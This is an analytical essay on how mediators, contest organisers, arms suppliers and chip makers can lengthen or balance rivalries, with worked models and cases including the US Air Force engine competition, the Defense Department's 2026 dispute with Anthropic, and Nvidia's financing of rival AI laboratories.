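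In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and the Argentine president dismissed it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO invasion seriously, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milošević believed the warning because Russia was on Serbia's side. He notes a rival account, in which Russia no longer sided with Milošević and the invasion threat mattered little. The two cases illustrate Kydd's theory but are too few to settle whether it is right.

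### What a mediator earns from delay

Kydd leaves out mediators who benefit from prolonging a conflict, but his reasoning extends to them. Such a mediator wants the holder to offer too little, so she will always call the challenger weak. She can mislead the sides only if they don't know what she gains, because a holder that knows will ignore her just as it ignores the peacemaker.

But a mediator can cause delay in other ways. Kydd acknowledges that mediators also make proposals and shape the agenda. A slow timetable causes delay even if nobody believes what the mediator says.

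Her reasons for using it depend on how she is paid. Take the party from the introduction that earned 10 a year and had an end payoff of 60, and suppose that it is a mediator who can stretch the talks from two years to five. If there is no risk of dismissal, stalling raises the value of her position from 66.7 to 73.3. Now suppose that stalling also creates a yearly risk d that the sides will replace her and pay her nothing more. Her position is then worth

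22/(0.3 + d),

which falls to 66.7 when d reaches 0.03. A 3 per cent yearly chance of losing the job to a rival mediator is enough to cancel the gain. The protection is weaker if changing mediators is difficult, or if the clients rarely check, as in the class actions that Helland and Klick studied.

Concern for her reputation can discourage a mediator from stalling, because the prospect of future work adds to her end payoff. In this example, a settlement worth more than 100 to her would remove the motive to stall, but reputation only has this effect if future clients can tell a stalled negotiation from a difficult one. A mediating government's end payoff may be political. Kydd mentions Henry Kissinger, who preferred that Egypt recover the Sinai after the 1973 war because this would help the United States win an ally and reduce Soviet influence. Prolonging the dispute would have delayed that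 gain.

A fee due only on settlement also discourages stalling, but it makes the mediator want an agreement of any kind, and the holder in Kydd's model won't believe such a mediator. Paying her partly for the quality of the agreement might help if the sides could agree on how to measure it.

### Help that arrives before the war

Third parties can also change how many conflicts begin. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) studies two sides that secretly decide whether to arm before they negotiate. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize and an armed side beats an unarmed one nine times out of ten. An armed side that fights gets an average of 0.72 of the prize against an unarmed rival and 0.4 against an armed one. It prefers war to an even split if it thinks its rival is more than about 31 per cent likely to be unarmed.

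Direct peace talks reduce this uncertainty, so fewer disputes end in war for any given level of arms. But safer disputes make arming more attractive. Meirowitz and colleagues find that when arming costs are in a middle range, the extra arming outweighs the benefit of talking, so the total risk of war rises.

A mediator can reduce the incentive to arm by hearing each side in private and then proposing a settlement. She sometimes keeps an armed side from learning that its rival is weak, so that the armed side accepts less. An unarmed side then gains little by pretending to be armed or by actually arming. The mediator needs no money or soldiers, but both sides must let her run the process. An arms supplier would therefore gain more from direct talks than from this kind of mediation, even though both aim to make peace.

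*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (2019), by the same team, examines outside aid. In its model, a challenger secretly decides whether to arm, and a government then makes it an offer. An unarmed challenger accepts a low offer, but an armed one accepts only a high offer, so a low offer to an armed challenger leads to war. The table applies the model's formulas to invented numbers. Arming costs 0.05 of the prize and raises the challenger's chance of victory from 20 to 45 per cent. A war leaves 0.8 of the prize intact if the challenger is unarmed and 0.6 if it is armed.

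| What the challenger and the government expect | Chance that the challenger arms | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 22% | 9.8% |
| Aid that saves another 0.1 of the prize in any war | 31% | 11.5% |
| Training that raises an armed challenger's chance of victory to 49% | 25% | 9.4% |
| Arms at half price | 22% | 4.9% |
| An embargo that raises the cost of arms above 0.11 | 0% | 0% |

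Humanitarian aid makes war more likely because it makes war less terrible. Cheap arms reduce the risk because they lead the government to make the high offer more often. An embargo prevents war only if it makes arms too expensive to be worth buying. A weaker embargo raises the risk because the challenger arms as often as before, but the government makes the high offer less often.

These results concern help that everyone expects before the challenger decides whether to arm. Both models treat war as a single gamble with no duration, so they can't show whether aid to a side already fighting prolongs the war. They do show that an outsider can increase the number of wars without lengthening any of them, even with good intentions.

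### Do outsiders lengthen civil wars?

There is less evidence than theory on how outside intervention affects the length of a war. Kydd supports his theory with a 2002 study by Regan, which found that conflicts with neutral third-party interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. He doesn't say how much longer, and comparing two kinds of intervention can't show whether either prolonged wars. But he also cites Walter's work on civil wars, which found that governments and rebels were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than on their own.

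Both findings are open to selection bias because outsiders choose where to intervene. Powell warns that this may seriously distort estimates of intervention's effects. Mediators also choose their disputes, or the disputants choose them. In a formal paper on mediation, Fey and Ramsay cite a count in which only 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 1996 had a mediator at some point. Mediation would look more effective than it is if a deal was already within reach in those crises, and less effective if they were the hardest ones.

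Comparisons of war length can also mislead even when sponsors do not choose which wars to enter. Suppose that wars end at a rate of 0.2 a year, and that a sponsor arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year and has no effect. A third of the wars will still be going when the sponsor arrives. These will last 8.3 years on average, and the others 3.3 years. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that outside support adds five years to a war. The gap exists only because a longer war gives a sponsor more time to arrive.

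A researcher can correct for this by counting a war as supported only from the day the support begins. It is harder to correct for sponsors choosing which wars to support, since no one can assign wars to sponsors at random. Wars can also last a long time without a sponsor. Chang, Sanders and Walia (2010), in *Conflict persistence*, attribute long civil wars in places such as Sierra Leone, Liberia and Angola to two sides with strong and nearly equal incentives to fight for power. Such wars may also attract outsiders, because a little help could decide them. The even match would then explain both the war's length and the sponsor's presence.

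## Buyers and organisers who keep contestants level

Many contests have an organiser, who sets the rules and benefits from the contestants' effort. A politician keeps the campaign contributions of every lobbyist, including those who fail, and an air force gets better offers when two companies compete for an order. A chip maker is in a similar position because developers race partly by buying its chips. Such a party may care more about how even the contest is than how long it lasts, since rivals usually try harder when they are evenly matched.

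The introduction's simplest contest, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, is known as a lottery contest. Suppose two sides value the prize at v₁ and v₂ and spend x₁ and x₂. Side 1 keeps spending until one more unit would bring in only one unit of expected prize:

v₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1.

Side 2 does the same with the labels swapped, and solving the two equations gives

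total effort = v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂).

If two contestants each value the prize at 10, each spends 2.5, for a total of 5. If they value it at 16 and 4, total spending falls to 3.2, even though the values still add up to 20. The stronger side spends 2.56 and wins 80 per cent of the time. It would have spent 4 against a rival that valued the prize as highly, but it can spend less against a weaker one. The weaker side spends 0.64, rather than the 1 it would have spent against an equal, because it will probably lose.

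An organiser can correct this by counting each unit the weaker side spends as four. Both sides then have an even chance of winning. The stronger side spends 4 and the weaker side 1, so the total is 5 again, but the stronger side's expected profit drops from 10.24 to 4. In *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2023) study an organiser who can bias the scoring and decide what the players learn about the prize. They find that total effort is always highest when the scoring offsets the initial inequality and both players have the same information.

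### Shutting out the strongest

Some organisers can't adjust the scoring but can choose who takes part. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, showed that a politician who wants the largest contributions may do best by excluding the lobbyists who value the favour most. They treat lobbying as an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays their bid. In *The all-pay auction with complete information* (1996), they note that researchers also use this auction to model R&D races.

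No fixed bid is safe in such an auction, because a rival could go slightly higher, so the bidders have to be unpredictable. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, set out what they do. The strongest bidder picks any amount between zero and v₂, the second-highest value, with equal likelihood, and so bids v₂/2 on average. The second bidder stays out with probability 1 − v₂/v₁ and otherwise bids over the same range. Everyone else bids nothing. Expected total effort is

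(v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁).

| Values of those allowed to bid | Average bid of the strongest | Average bid of the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 6 and 5 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 6 and 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

The bidder with a value of 6 stays out 62.5 per cent of the time when facing the bidder with a value of 16. Once the favourite is excluded, the weaker of the two remaining bidders stays out only a sixth of the time. This works only if the remaining two bidders' values are close. If the third bidder's value were 4 instead of 5, excluding the favourite would lower the total to 3.3.

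Gale and Stegeman object that the result depends on the politician having to reward the highest bid. Suppose instead that the favourite wins only if it beats everyone else by a margin announced in advance. The favourite adds the margin to its bid, and the others bid as before. With values of 16, 6 and 5, the margin can be almost 10, which raises total bids to about 14.1, three times what exclusion brings in. The favourite still wins 81 per cent of the time. A penalty on the leader can therefore take more of the leader's money without making the contest closer. Under this rule, the organiser would gain slightly by dropping the middle bidder and letting the favourite face the weakest.

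Luck also weakens the case for excluding the favourite. In a lottery contest, the same three bidders would all spend something, for a total of 4.7, compared with 2.7 if the favourite were excluded. An AI race is closer to a lottery if the developer with less computing power sometimes wins, so a supplier would have little reason to turn away its biggest spender.

### Contests over time

In the contests so far, everyone moves once, so nobody can fall behind. Contestants can fall behind in McAfee's tug-of-war, where each round moves the front one step. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, by Konrad and Kovenock, is about contests of the same type. A very small tug-of-war shows how a lead can end the spending.

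Two equal sides compete for a prize that each values at 10. Whoever spends more wins the round, and the first side to get two rounds ahead takes the prize. If one side is a round ahead, the other can at best draw level. But level rivals in an all-pay auction spend, on average, as much as they expect to win, so drawing level is worth nothing. The follower therefore gives up, and the leader wins the next round by spending next to nothing. Since the first round decides the contest, each side spends 5 on it on average, for a total of 10.

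An organiser whose income comes from the contestants' spending collects 10 if the sides start level and almost nothing if one starts a round ahead, so it would like to level them before the contest begins. Promising to rescue whichever side falls behind later may not help the organiser, because the sides would then spend less on the first round. Their total spending never exceeds 10 on average, since a side that expected to lose money would stay out. The rescue could therefore make the contest longer without increasing the organiser's income.

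Smith and Moscarini (2007), in *Optimal Dynamic Contests*, add luck. Two players spend effort continuously to build a lead in points, and the first to reach a set lead wins. The organiser chooses the prize and may penalise or boost whoever is ahead. Even an organiser who doesn't have to pay for the prize does better to limit it, because too large a prize causes intense competition at the start, followed by low effort unless the lead is very small. Smith and Moscarini show how to compute the best rule for penalties and boosts numerically, but they only conjecture that it penalises the leader so that the laggard doesn't give up. They acknowledge that such a rule weakens incentives at the outset, since a player who expects a penalty for leading has less reason to take the lead. People who say that organisers want close races often assume that this conjecture is true.

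An organiser can also divide the prize between rounds. In Clark and Nilssen (2018), *Beating the Matthew Effect*, one of two contestants has a head start in the first of two all-pay auctions, and winning the first gives an advantage in the second. If the head start is large, the organiser gets the most effort by putting the whole prize into the first auction, which means running a single contest. If it is smaller, a second prize gives the contestant who is behind a chance to overturn the lead, and total effort can reach the value of the prize.

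Liu (2023) models contests in which players choose between steady progress and a risky move that may help or hurt them. A follower about to drop out takes the risky move however low its return. The leader sometimes takes it too, when the return is moderate, to pre-empt the follower. An organiser that keeps the follower closer might therefore reduce reckless moves as well as keep contestants spending.

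### When a leader's effort spurs the follower

All of this assumes that a leader's effort discourages its rival. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, point out that the lottery contest has this assumption built into its formula. They propose another, in which a player spending x against a rival spending y wins with probability

P = ½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy).

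Here c is the return on the first bit of effort, b makes further effort less productive, and a determines how the players affect each other. If a is positive, extra effort by the higher spender makes the lower spender's effort less effective, which Sorokin and Matros call suppression. If a is negative, the extra effort makes the lower spender's effort more effective, which they call empowerment.

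If c = 1 and b = 0.5, raising the higher spender's spending from 0.6 to 0.7 changes how much its rival, still at 0.2, gains from spending another 0.01. That gain falls from 0.68 to 0.59 percentage points when a = 1, but rises from 0.92 to 1.01 when a = −1.

In research, whether a company's spending hurts or helps its rival depends on how easily knowledge spreads. Strong patents let a company that outspends its rival keep the results for itself, so the rival's own research achieves less. The same spending helps rivals if they can copy, license or reverse-engineer the results, or hire away staff. AI developers who learn from each other's published methods would benefit in this way, and a supplier wouldn't have to help the laggard because the leader's research would already be doing so.

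Third parties can also change whether one contestant's lead helps or hurts the other. Sorokin and Matros give the example of two politicians, one outspending the other. Donors who want favours from the next office-holder back the likely winner, which makes the trailing politician's money less effective. Media outlets that depend on their audience for income have reason to scrutinise a visible leader, which helps the one behind. They keep the election close because that is good for business, and may never have thought about the outcome.

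Sorokin and Matros find that when both players know each other's costs, effort peaks at a moderate degree of suppression, so an organiser who wants effort would prefer that to empowerment. Such an organiser should also hide what it knows about the players' costs when there is suppression and reveal it when there is empowerment. However, their model has only one round, and its "leader" is whoever is spending more, who may not be the player closer to the finish.

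### When balance isn't worth having

Deng and colleagues stress that the best contest depends on what the organiser wants, which need not be the most total effort. If a product is as good as the effort behind it, a buyer who can use only the winner's product wants the winner's effort to be as high as possible. In the earlier example, where the sides have values of 16 and 4, the winner's effort averages 2.2 without a handicap. Counting each unit of the weaker side's effort as four raises this average to 2.5. Counting each unit as about 2.4 raises it to 2.7, although total effort is then only 4.7. This buyer does best with a milder handicap, which leaves the stronger side a 62 per cent chance of winning.

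A buyer in a hurry has even less reason to keep the contestants level. Suppose a leading developer needs 20 units of computing power to finish a system, its rival needs 40, and a government has 20 units a year to hand out. If the leader gets everything, the first system is ready in one year. If the two get equal amounts, it takes two years. If the government gives the leader only a third, so that both developers finish together, it takes three.

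Keeping the developers level prolongs this race because the finish line and the supply of computing power are both fixed. A supplier paid by the unit would collect three years of income instead of one, but a government racing another state would lose two years. If the rivalry led the developers to find more computing power, the delay would shrink and might disappear.

### The Air Force and its two engine makers

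Until the early 1980s, Pratt & Whitney had a monopoly on the high-performance engines in the US Air Force's two main fighters, the F-15 and the F-16. In 1983 the Air Force decided to make Pratt & Whitney compete with General Electric every year, a contest that became known as the Great Engine War. In the first round, announced in February 1984, General Electric won orders for 120 engines and Pratt & Whitney for 40.

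Pratt & Whitney had nearly got none of the order. According to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, its prices rose steeply for anything less than the entire order. The Air Force gave it a share anyway because it thought competition had to continue. *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition*, by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that splitting the order cost more than giving all of it to either company. The Air Force defended the extra cost by pointing to savings in future rounds, more responsive contractors and a larger production base for wartime.

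Here a buyer knowingly paid extra to keep a losing bidder in business, and explained why. This is much stronger evidence of deliberate balancing than sales to both sides at the market price. The Air Force could also be patient, because it received engines every year without waiting for a final winner. If one company had dropped out, the Air Force would have been left with a monopolist again.

The lead later changed hands, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pratt & Whitney No. 1 in Air Force Engine Orders* and *GE Beaten for Biggest Share of Jet Engine Business* recorded:

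| Fiscal year | General Electric | Pratt & Whitney |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 75% | 25% |
| 1986 | 54% | 46% |
| 1988 | 45% (147 engines) | 55% (181 engines) |
| 1990 | 36% (39 engines) | 64% (70 engines) |

General Electric was still ahead in 1987, having won a total of 517 engines to its rival's 358. Air Force Secretary Russell Rourke claimed improvements in engine prices, warranties and the contractors' willingness to compete, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GE Still Top Engine Builder for Air Force*. According to a chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the competition led to much lower prices and better engines, whose hottest parts could run for at least 4,000 cycles between overhauls instead of 1,800.

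Rourke was defending his own service's policy, and the magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force. Low technical risk could also explain some of the improvement, because both companies were making small changes to existing engines. Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, give it as one reason for what they call the exceptional success of the two development programmes. Nobody can say how much Pratt & Whitney would have improved its engine if it had kept the monopoly. The lessons were still disputed a quarter of a century later, when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009) described the debate over whether to buy a second engine for the F-35.

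### The Defense Department's AI suppliers

On 14 July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. These look like the engine awards, but the $200 million is a ceiling, so the Department may still place orders of different sizes with each company. The office also said that it wanted to speed up the Department's use of AI, and didn't mention wanting to keep any of the four in the race.

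Within a year the Department was trying to remove one of them, Anthropic, whose terms prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and in February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the summary of a court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. Three days later the Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

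Besides cancelling a contract, the government banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Having other suppliers made the ultimatum less risky for the Department. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. The Air Force had used its second supplier to bargain over prices and warranties, whereas the Department was bargaining over what a supplier could forbid it to do. This kind of competition could push developers to drop their restrictions. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in an October 2026 court filing, warning that no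 developer could keep its safeguards if any safeguard the Department disliked might get the developer blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

But a second supplier can't necessarily replace the first. Anthropic says it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks. The Department gave itself up to six months to remove them. The former officials say the Department remained interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. They were arguing for a rehearing of Anthropic's case, so they had reason to emphasise what the Department would lose without the company.

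The Department shut out a leading developer, but the documented dispute was about terms of use. There is no sign that the Department expected the remaining companies to try harder as a result, so it would be a mistake to treat this as an example of the exclusion principle.

The courts have disagreed about whether the exclusion was legal, partly because Hegseth relied on two laws. In August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic under one of them. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had retaliated unlawfully.

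The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that in April the court declined to suspend the exclusion and was reluctant to manage "how, and through whom" the military obtained AI during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority didn't require hostile intent. It was enough that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation, and that a refusal during active operations might cost lives. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

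Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree. In the meantime, the California victory doesn't protect contractors who use Claude in government work because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes, the government needed to win only one case.

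The exclusion doesn't seem to have pushed Anthropic out of the race among companies. Harris and Cho describe caution among contractors but also a surge in public use of Claude. The Air Force could control how close the fighter engine contest remained because it decided how many engines each company built for it. The Defense Department is one of many customers for AI models, and an order worth at most $200 million gives it far less control over which developers keep up.

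## Nvidia and the rival laboratories it supplies and finances

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, may be able to determine which developers keep up, whereas the Defense Department buys too little AI to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all use Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has invested in several competing laboratories. It might want a long race, a close race or simply more orders, and most of what it does is consistent with all three.

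### Sales and purchase commitments

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in 93 per cent of the revenue.

Nvidia divides its data-centre customers into two groups (NVIDIA, 2026). Hyperscale customers are the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and the second group is everyone else, from specialised AI clouds to factories. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts the quarter's sales at $60.1 billion to the first group and $47.5 billion to the second, so hyperscale customers provide just over half of Nvidia's revenue. Their share of data-centre sales fell from 69 to 56 per cent in a year because sales to the second group almost tripled.

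These figures do not list laboratories separately, and laboratories rent many of their chips from cloud companies. In August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that demand from AI laboratories would contribute about a quarter of the company's business next year, Fortune (2026) reported. Nvidia expects revenue of about $424 billion in the financial year to January 2027 and growth of about 75 per cent the year after. A quarter of that second year's revenue would be roughly $185 billion.

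Nvidia has also made large commitments to its own suppliers for components and manufacturing capacity, which reached $390 billion in October, up from $119 billion six months earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, $69 billion falls due by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following year, and the remaining $118 billion later. If the race ended suddenly in 2027, Nvidia would lose orders but still have to pay for parts, so a sudden end would be worse for it than one it could see coming.

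### Who runs the company

Kress has been interim chief executive since Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and longtime head, resigned. On 8 November the board announced an investigation after press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. It accepted his resignation on 11 November, and Nvidia announced it the next day. The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026) notes that neither the announcement nor the regulatory filing gave a reason. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) later reported that he had resigned after the disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct.

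Huang said on 17 November that he was willing to return if the board thought this was in the company's interest, according to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026). The board's new chair, Harvey Jones, ruled it out the same day.

Huang was central to Nvidia's deals with its customers, and investors feared that the company would finance fewer customers without him. Kress told investors that Nvidia would continue to be "disciplined and selective", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. If the deals continue under a new chief executive, they probably reflect the company's interests more than Huang's enthusiasm.

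### Money paid, promised and discussed

Newspapers often add up Nvidia's deals with its customers, which makes it hard to see how much money has changed hands. On 25 October Nvidia held shares worth $109.7 billion in other companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Of this, $44.2 billion was in listed companies and most of the rest in private ones. These totals don't show the value of Nvidia's stake in each laboratory, and they are book values, which may differ from what Nvidia paid.

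Nvidia's largest guarantee is for a campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building. OpenAI will lease nine buildings there for 20 years, and they will house only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. The guarantee can expose Nvidia to as much as $105 billion and covers the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, 2026). It takes effect for each building when that building is ready for use, then shrinks as OpenAI pays, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

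*Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) examines the filings. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in the financial year that begins on 31 January 2028. It would then owe a main payment only if OpenAI defaulted and failed to remedy the default, and Nvidia could first check the claim and might choose another remedy. But Nvidia paid SB Energy $1.5 billion in advance for shares on the day it agreed to the guarantees. It has committed a further $23 billion, mostly for conditional share purchases.

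Nvidia also supports neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Under agreements worth $32 billion, it promises them a minimum income and receives a share of rental revenue above that level. In August it was also guaranteeing up to $3.5 billion of lease obligations for some AI cloud companies, according to Kress's commentary, which Jon Peddie Research quotes.

| Arrangement | Amount | Status |
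|---|---|---|
| Shares in SB Energy | $1.5 billion | Paid on 17 August 2026 |
| Shares in other companies | $109.7 billion | Held on 25 October 2026 |
| Further commitments, mostly to buy shares | $23 billion | Conditional, due by January 2028 |
| Guarantee for OpenAI's buildings in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Signed on 17 August 2026, nothing paid |
| All other guarantees | Up to $13 billion | Nothing paid by 17 November 2026 |
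| Agreements with neoclouds | $32 billion | Outstanding in October 2026 |
| Financing platforms with six investment firms | Over $500 billion of other people's money | Announced in August 2026, final contracts still to come |
| Proposed partnerships and financing | Over $750 billion | Under discussion in August 2026 |
| Guarantee for an OpenAI data centre project | Up to $250 billion | Under discussion in August 2026 |

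The information on the financing platforms comes from Nvidia's August results, and the last two rows come from Axios, which cited Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal. Nvidia would be risking its own money on only part of the $750 billion. The guarantee Nvidia signed in Ohio is less than half the size of the one under discussion and may have resulted from those talks.

Nvidia lends to its customers in a less visible way by waiting longer for payment. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, calculated that the average wait rose from 45 to 60 days in the quarter to July, when customers owed Nvidia $63 billion. By late October they owed $81 billion, or about 64 days of sales.

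Nvidia is also a customer of some of the companies it supplies. It has committed $102 billion to cloud services and data-centre leases, partly to develop its own AI models.

### Why several buyers are better than one

A chip maker has three reasons to prefer many rival buyers to a single winner, and the first is that rivals spend more in total. In the lottery contest from the previous section, n equal rivals who each value the prize at v together spend

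v(n − 1)/n.

With a prize worth 10, a lone contestant has no reason to spend anything on winning. Two contestants spend a total of 5, three spend 6.7, four spend 7.5 and five spend 8. The second contestant is therefore worth ten times as much to the supplier as the fifth. On this reasoning, Nvidia should care a lot about avoiding a monopoly but very little about rescuing the weakest of five laboratories. A monopolist would still buy chips to serve its customers, however, so Nvidia would lose less from a monopoly than in the model.

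Nvidia's management has noticed the benefit of having several buyers. In the August results release (NVIDIA, 2026), Huang explained the growth in demand by saying that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout", whereas several frontier laboratories were now expanding in parallel. His remark shows that he understood the benefit to Nvidia, but not that he did anything to keep the laboratories evenly matched.

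The second reason is bargaining power. A customer that buys half of a supplier's output can demand a discount that one of twenty equal customers couldn't. Nvidia needs little protection from such demands during a shortage. It keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct cost of its products, and it plans to revise its prices in 2027 to offset higher costs. Having many buyers will matter more once chips are plentiful.

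The third reason is that a single winner could afford to design its own chips. Suppose a design team costs 12 a year and cuts a laboratory's spending on chips by 30 per cent. The team pays for itself only if the laboratory would otherwise spend more than 40 a year. Four laboratories that spend 25 each would therefore keep buying, and the supplier would sell 100 a year. If one laboratory won and spent 60, it would save money by designing its own chips, and the supplier's sales would fall to zero.

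Real laboratories may already have passed this threshold. Axios reports that OpenAI still relies on Nvidia for training but has released its own chip for answering users' queries. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are developing chips too. Nvidia's financing may help its customers grow large enough to replace it. Tom's Hardware reports that Kress largely avoided the question when an analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against such chips.

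The argument is stronger for neoclouds. Daniel Newman, an analyst quoted by Asianet Newsable, calls Nvidia's support for them its biggest sustained bet on cloud companies that won't design competing chips. If he is right, Nvidia is strengthening smaller cloud companies against the largest ones. That would balance power among cloud companies rather than laboratories, and neoclouds rent their chips to both leading and trailing laboratories.

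PitchBook, a research firm that Axios cites, says Nvidia invests in several laboratories because it doesn't care which of them wins as long as they buy its chips. Such a supplier may still care a great deal about when the race is won, or whether the losers keep buying chips afterwards.

### Who gets the scarce chips

Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone who wants them. In August it forecast growth of about 70 per cent in its next financial year, which Kress called a "supply-constrained outlook" (NVIDIA, 2026). Customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling (SiliconANGLE, *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter*, 2026). If those forecasts were accurate, Nvidia could meet about 85 per cent of demand.

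Nvidia has absorbed higher costs to honour existing orders at the agreed prices, instead of raising prices until some buyers give up, as ordinarily happens in a shortage. It therefore has to decide who gets the chips. The rental market suggests that buyers would pay more. Owners of Hopper chips, an older generation, are renting them out again at up to twice the original price, and rents for the newer B300 have risen more than 60 per cent since its introduction, according to an investor's analysis in Asianet Newsable.

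This makes balancing cheap for Nvidia, which loses nothing this year by serving a laggard before a leader if both have agreed to pay the same price. It also makes balancing hard to detect, because Nvidia wouldn't have to turn away a higher bidder. Nvidia could just as easily move a favourite to the front of the queue.

A scarce chip is also worth something to a laboratory because a rival doesn't get it, as in the model by Jehiel and colleagues. A seller who wanted to exploit this would auction its chips. Nvidia sells at fixed prices, which suggests that it is willing to give up some profit this year to keep customers for many years.

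There is little public evidence of how Nvidia allocates its chips. Its results group customers together and don't show whose orders it filled first. In its August release, Nvidia named CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius among the first companies with working systems from its new Vera Rubin generation. CoreWeave and Nebius are neoclouds, which fits the idea that Nvidia favours them, but the list doesn't show how many chips each company received or who had ordered first. In the following quarter, sales to hyperscale customers grew by 23 per cent and sales to other customers by 18 per cent, so any preference for smaller buyers was too weak to show up in the totals.

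### If computing power has increasing returns

In Vesperoni's model, an arms dealer may favour one customer if doubling that customer's arms more than doubles its strength. The dealer in the model can make as many arms as it likes. Nvidia has a limited number of chips and can sell them all, so such increasing returns would hardly affect its income this year, though they would affect how quickly the race ends.

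Suppose a supplier has four units of computing power and gives three to one laboratory and one to another, and each laboratory's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. If strength is the square of computing power, the first laboratory wins 90 per cent of the time. If strength is the square root, it wins only 63 per cent of the time. A supplier that wanted the race to last would have to divide its chips carefully under increasing returns, because even a modest preference for the leader could settle the race. With decreasing returns, the race would stay fairly close even if the supplier paid no attention to it.

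It isn't clear which case applies. Each addition of computing power might improve a model less than the last and still bring a growing commercial advantage, if most customers choose the best model. Jay Goldberg, an analyst who recommends selling Nvidia's shares, describes to Axios a future in which the gap between the top models shrinks and AI becomes a commodity. That would suggest decreasing returns, and it would also be bad for Nvidia, whose position is strongest in chips for training new models.

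### Does Nvidia's money work like a sponsor's subsidy?

In the war of attrition, the sponsor profited from subsidising both sides only if it earned more each year from the fight than it could by investing the payoff it would receive when the fight ended. The difference had to be at least three times the cost of the subsidy, so a subsidy of 10 required a difference of at least 30.

A chip maker that subsidises its customers may get much of the money back. If they spend the whole subsidy on additional chips from it and it keeps 75 per cent of each sale, a subsidy of 10 costs it only 2.5. The hurdle falls from 30 to 7.5, so a supplier can profit from prolonging the race in cases where an ordinary sponsor would not.

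This works only if the subsidy produces additional sales. When chips are scarce, the supplier could have sold the same chips to someone else, so the subsidy costs it the full 10. Nvidia still provides financing during a shortage, partly because customers also need somewhere to put the chips. Kress said in November that land, power and building shells would be a priority in future financing. Nvidia also gets shares, and in Ohio it gets buildings that will hold almost nothing but its own systems for 20 years. These benefits are enough to explain the financing, even if Nvidia has no wish to prolong the race.

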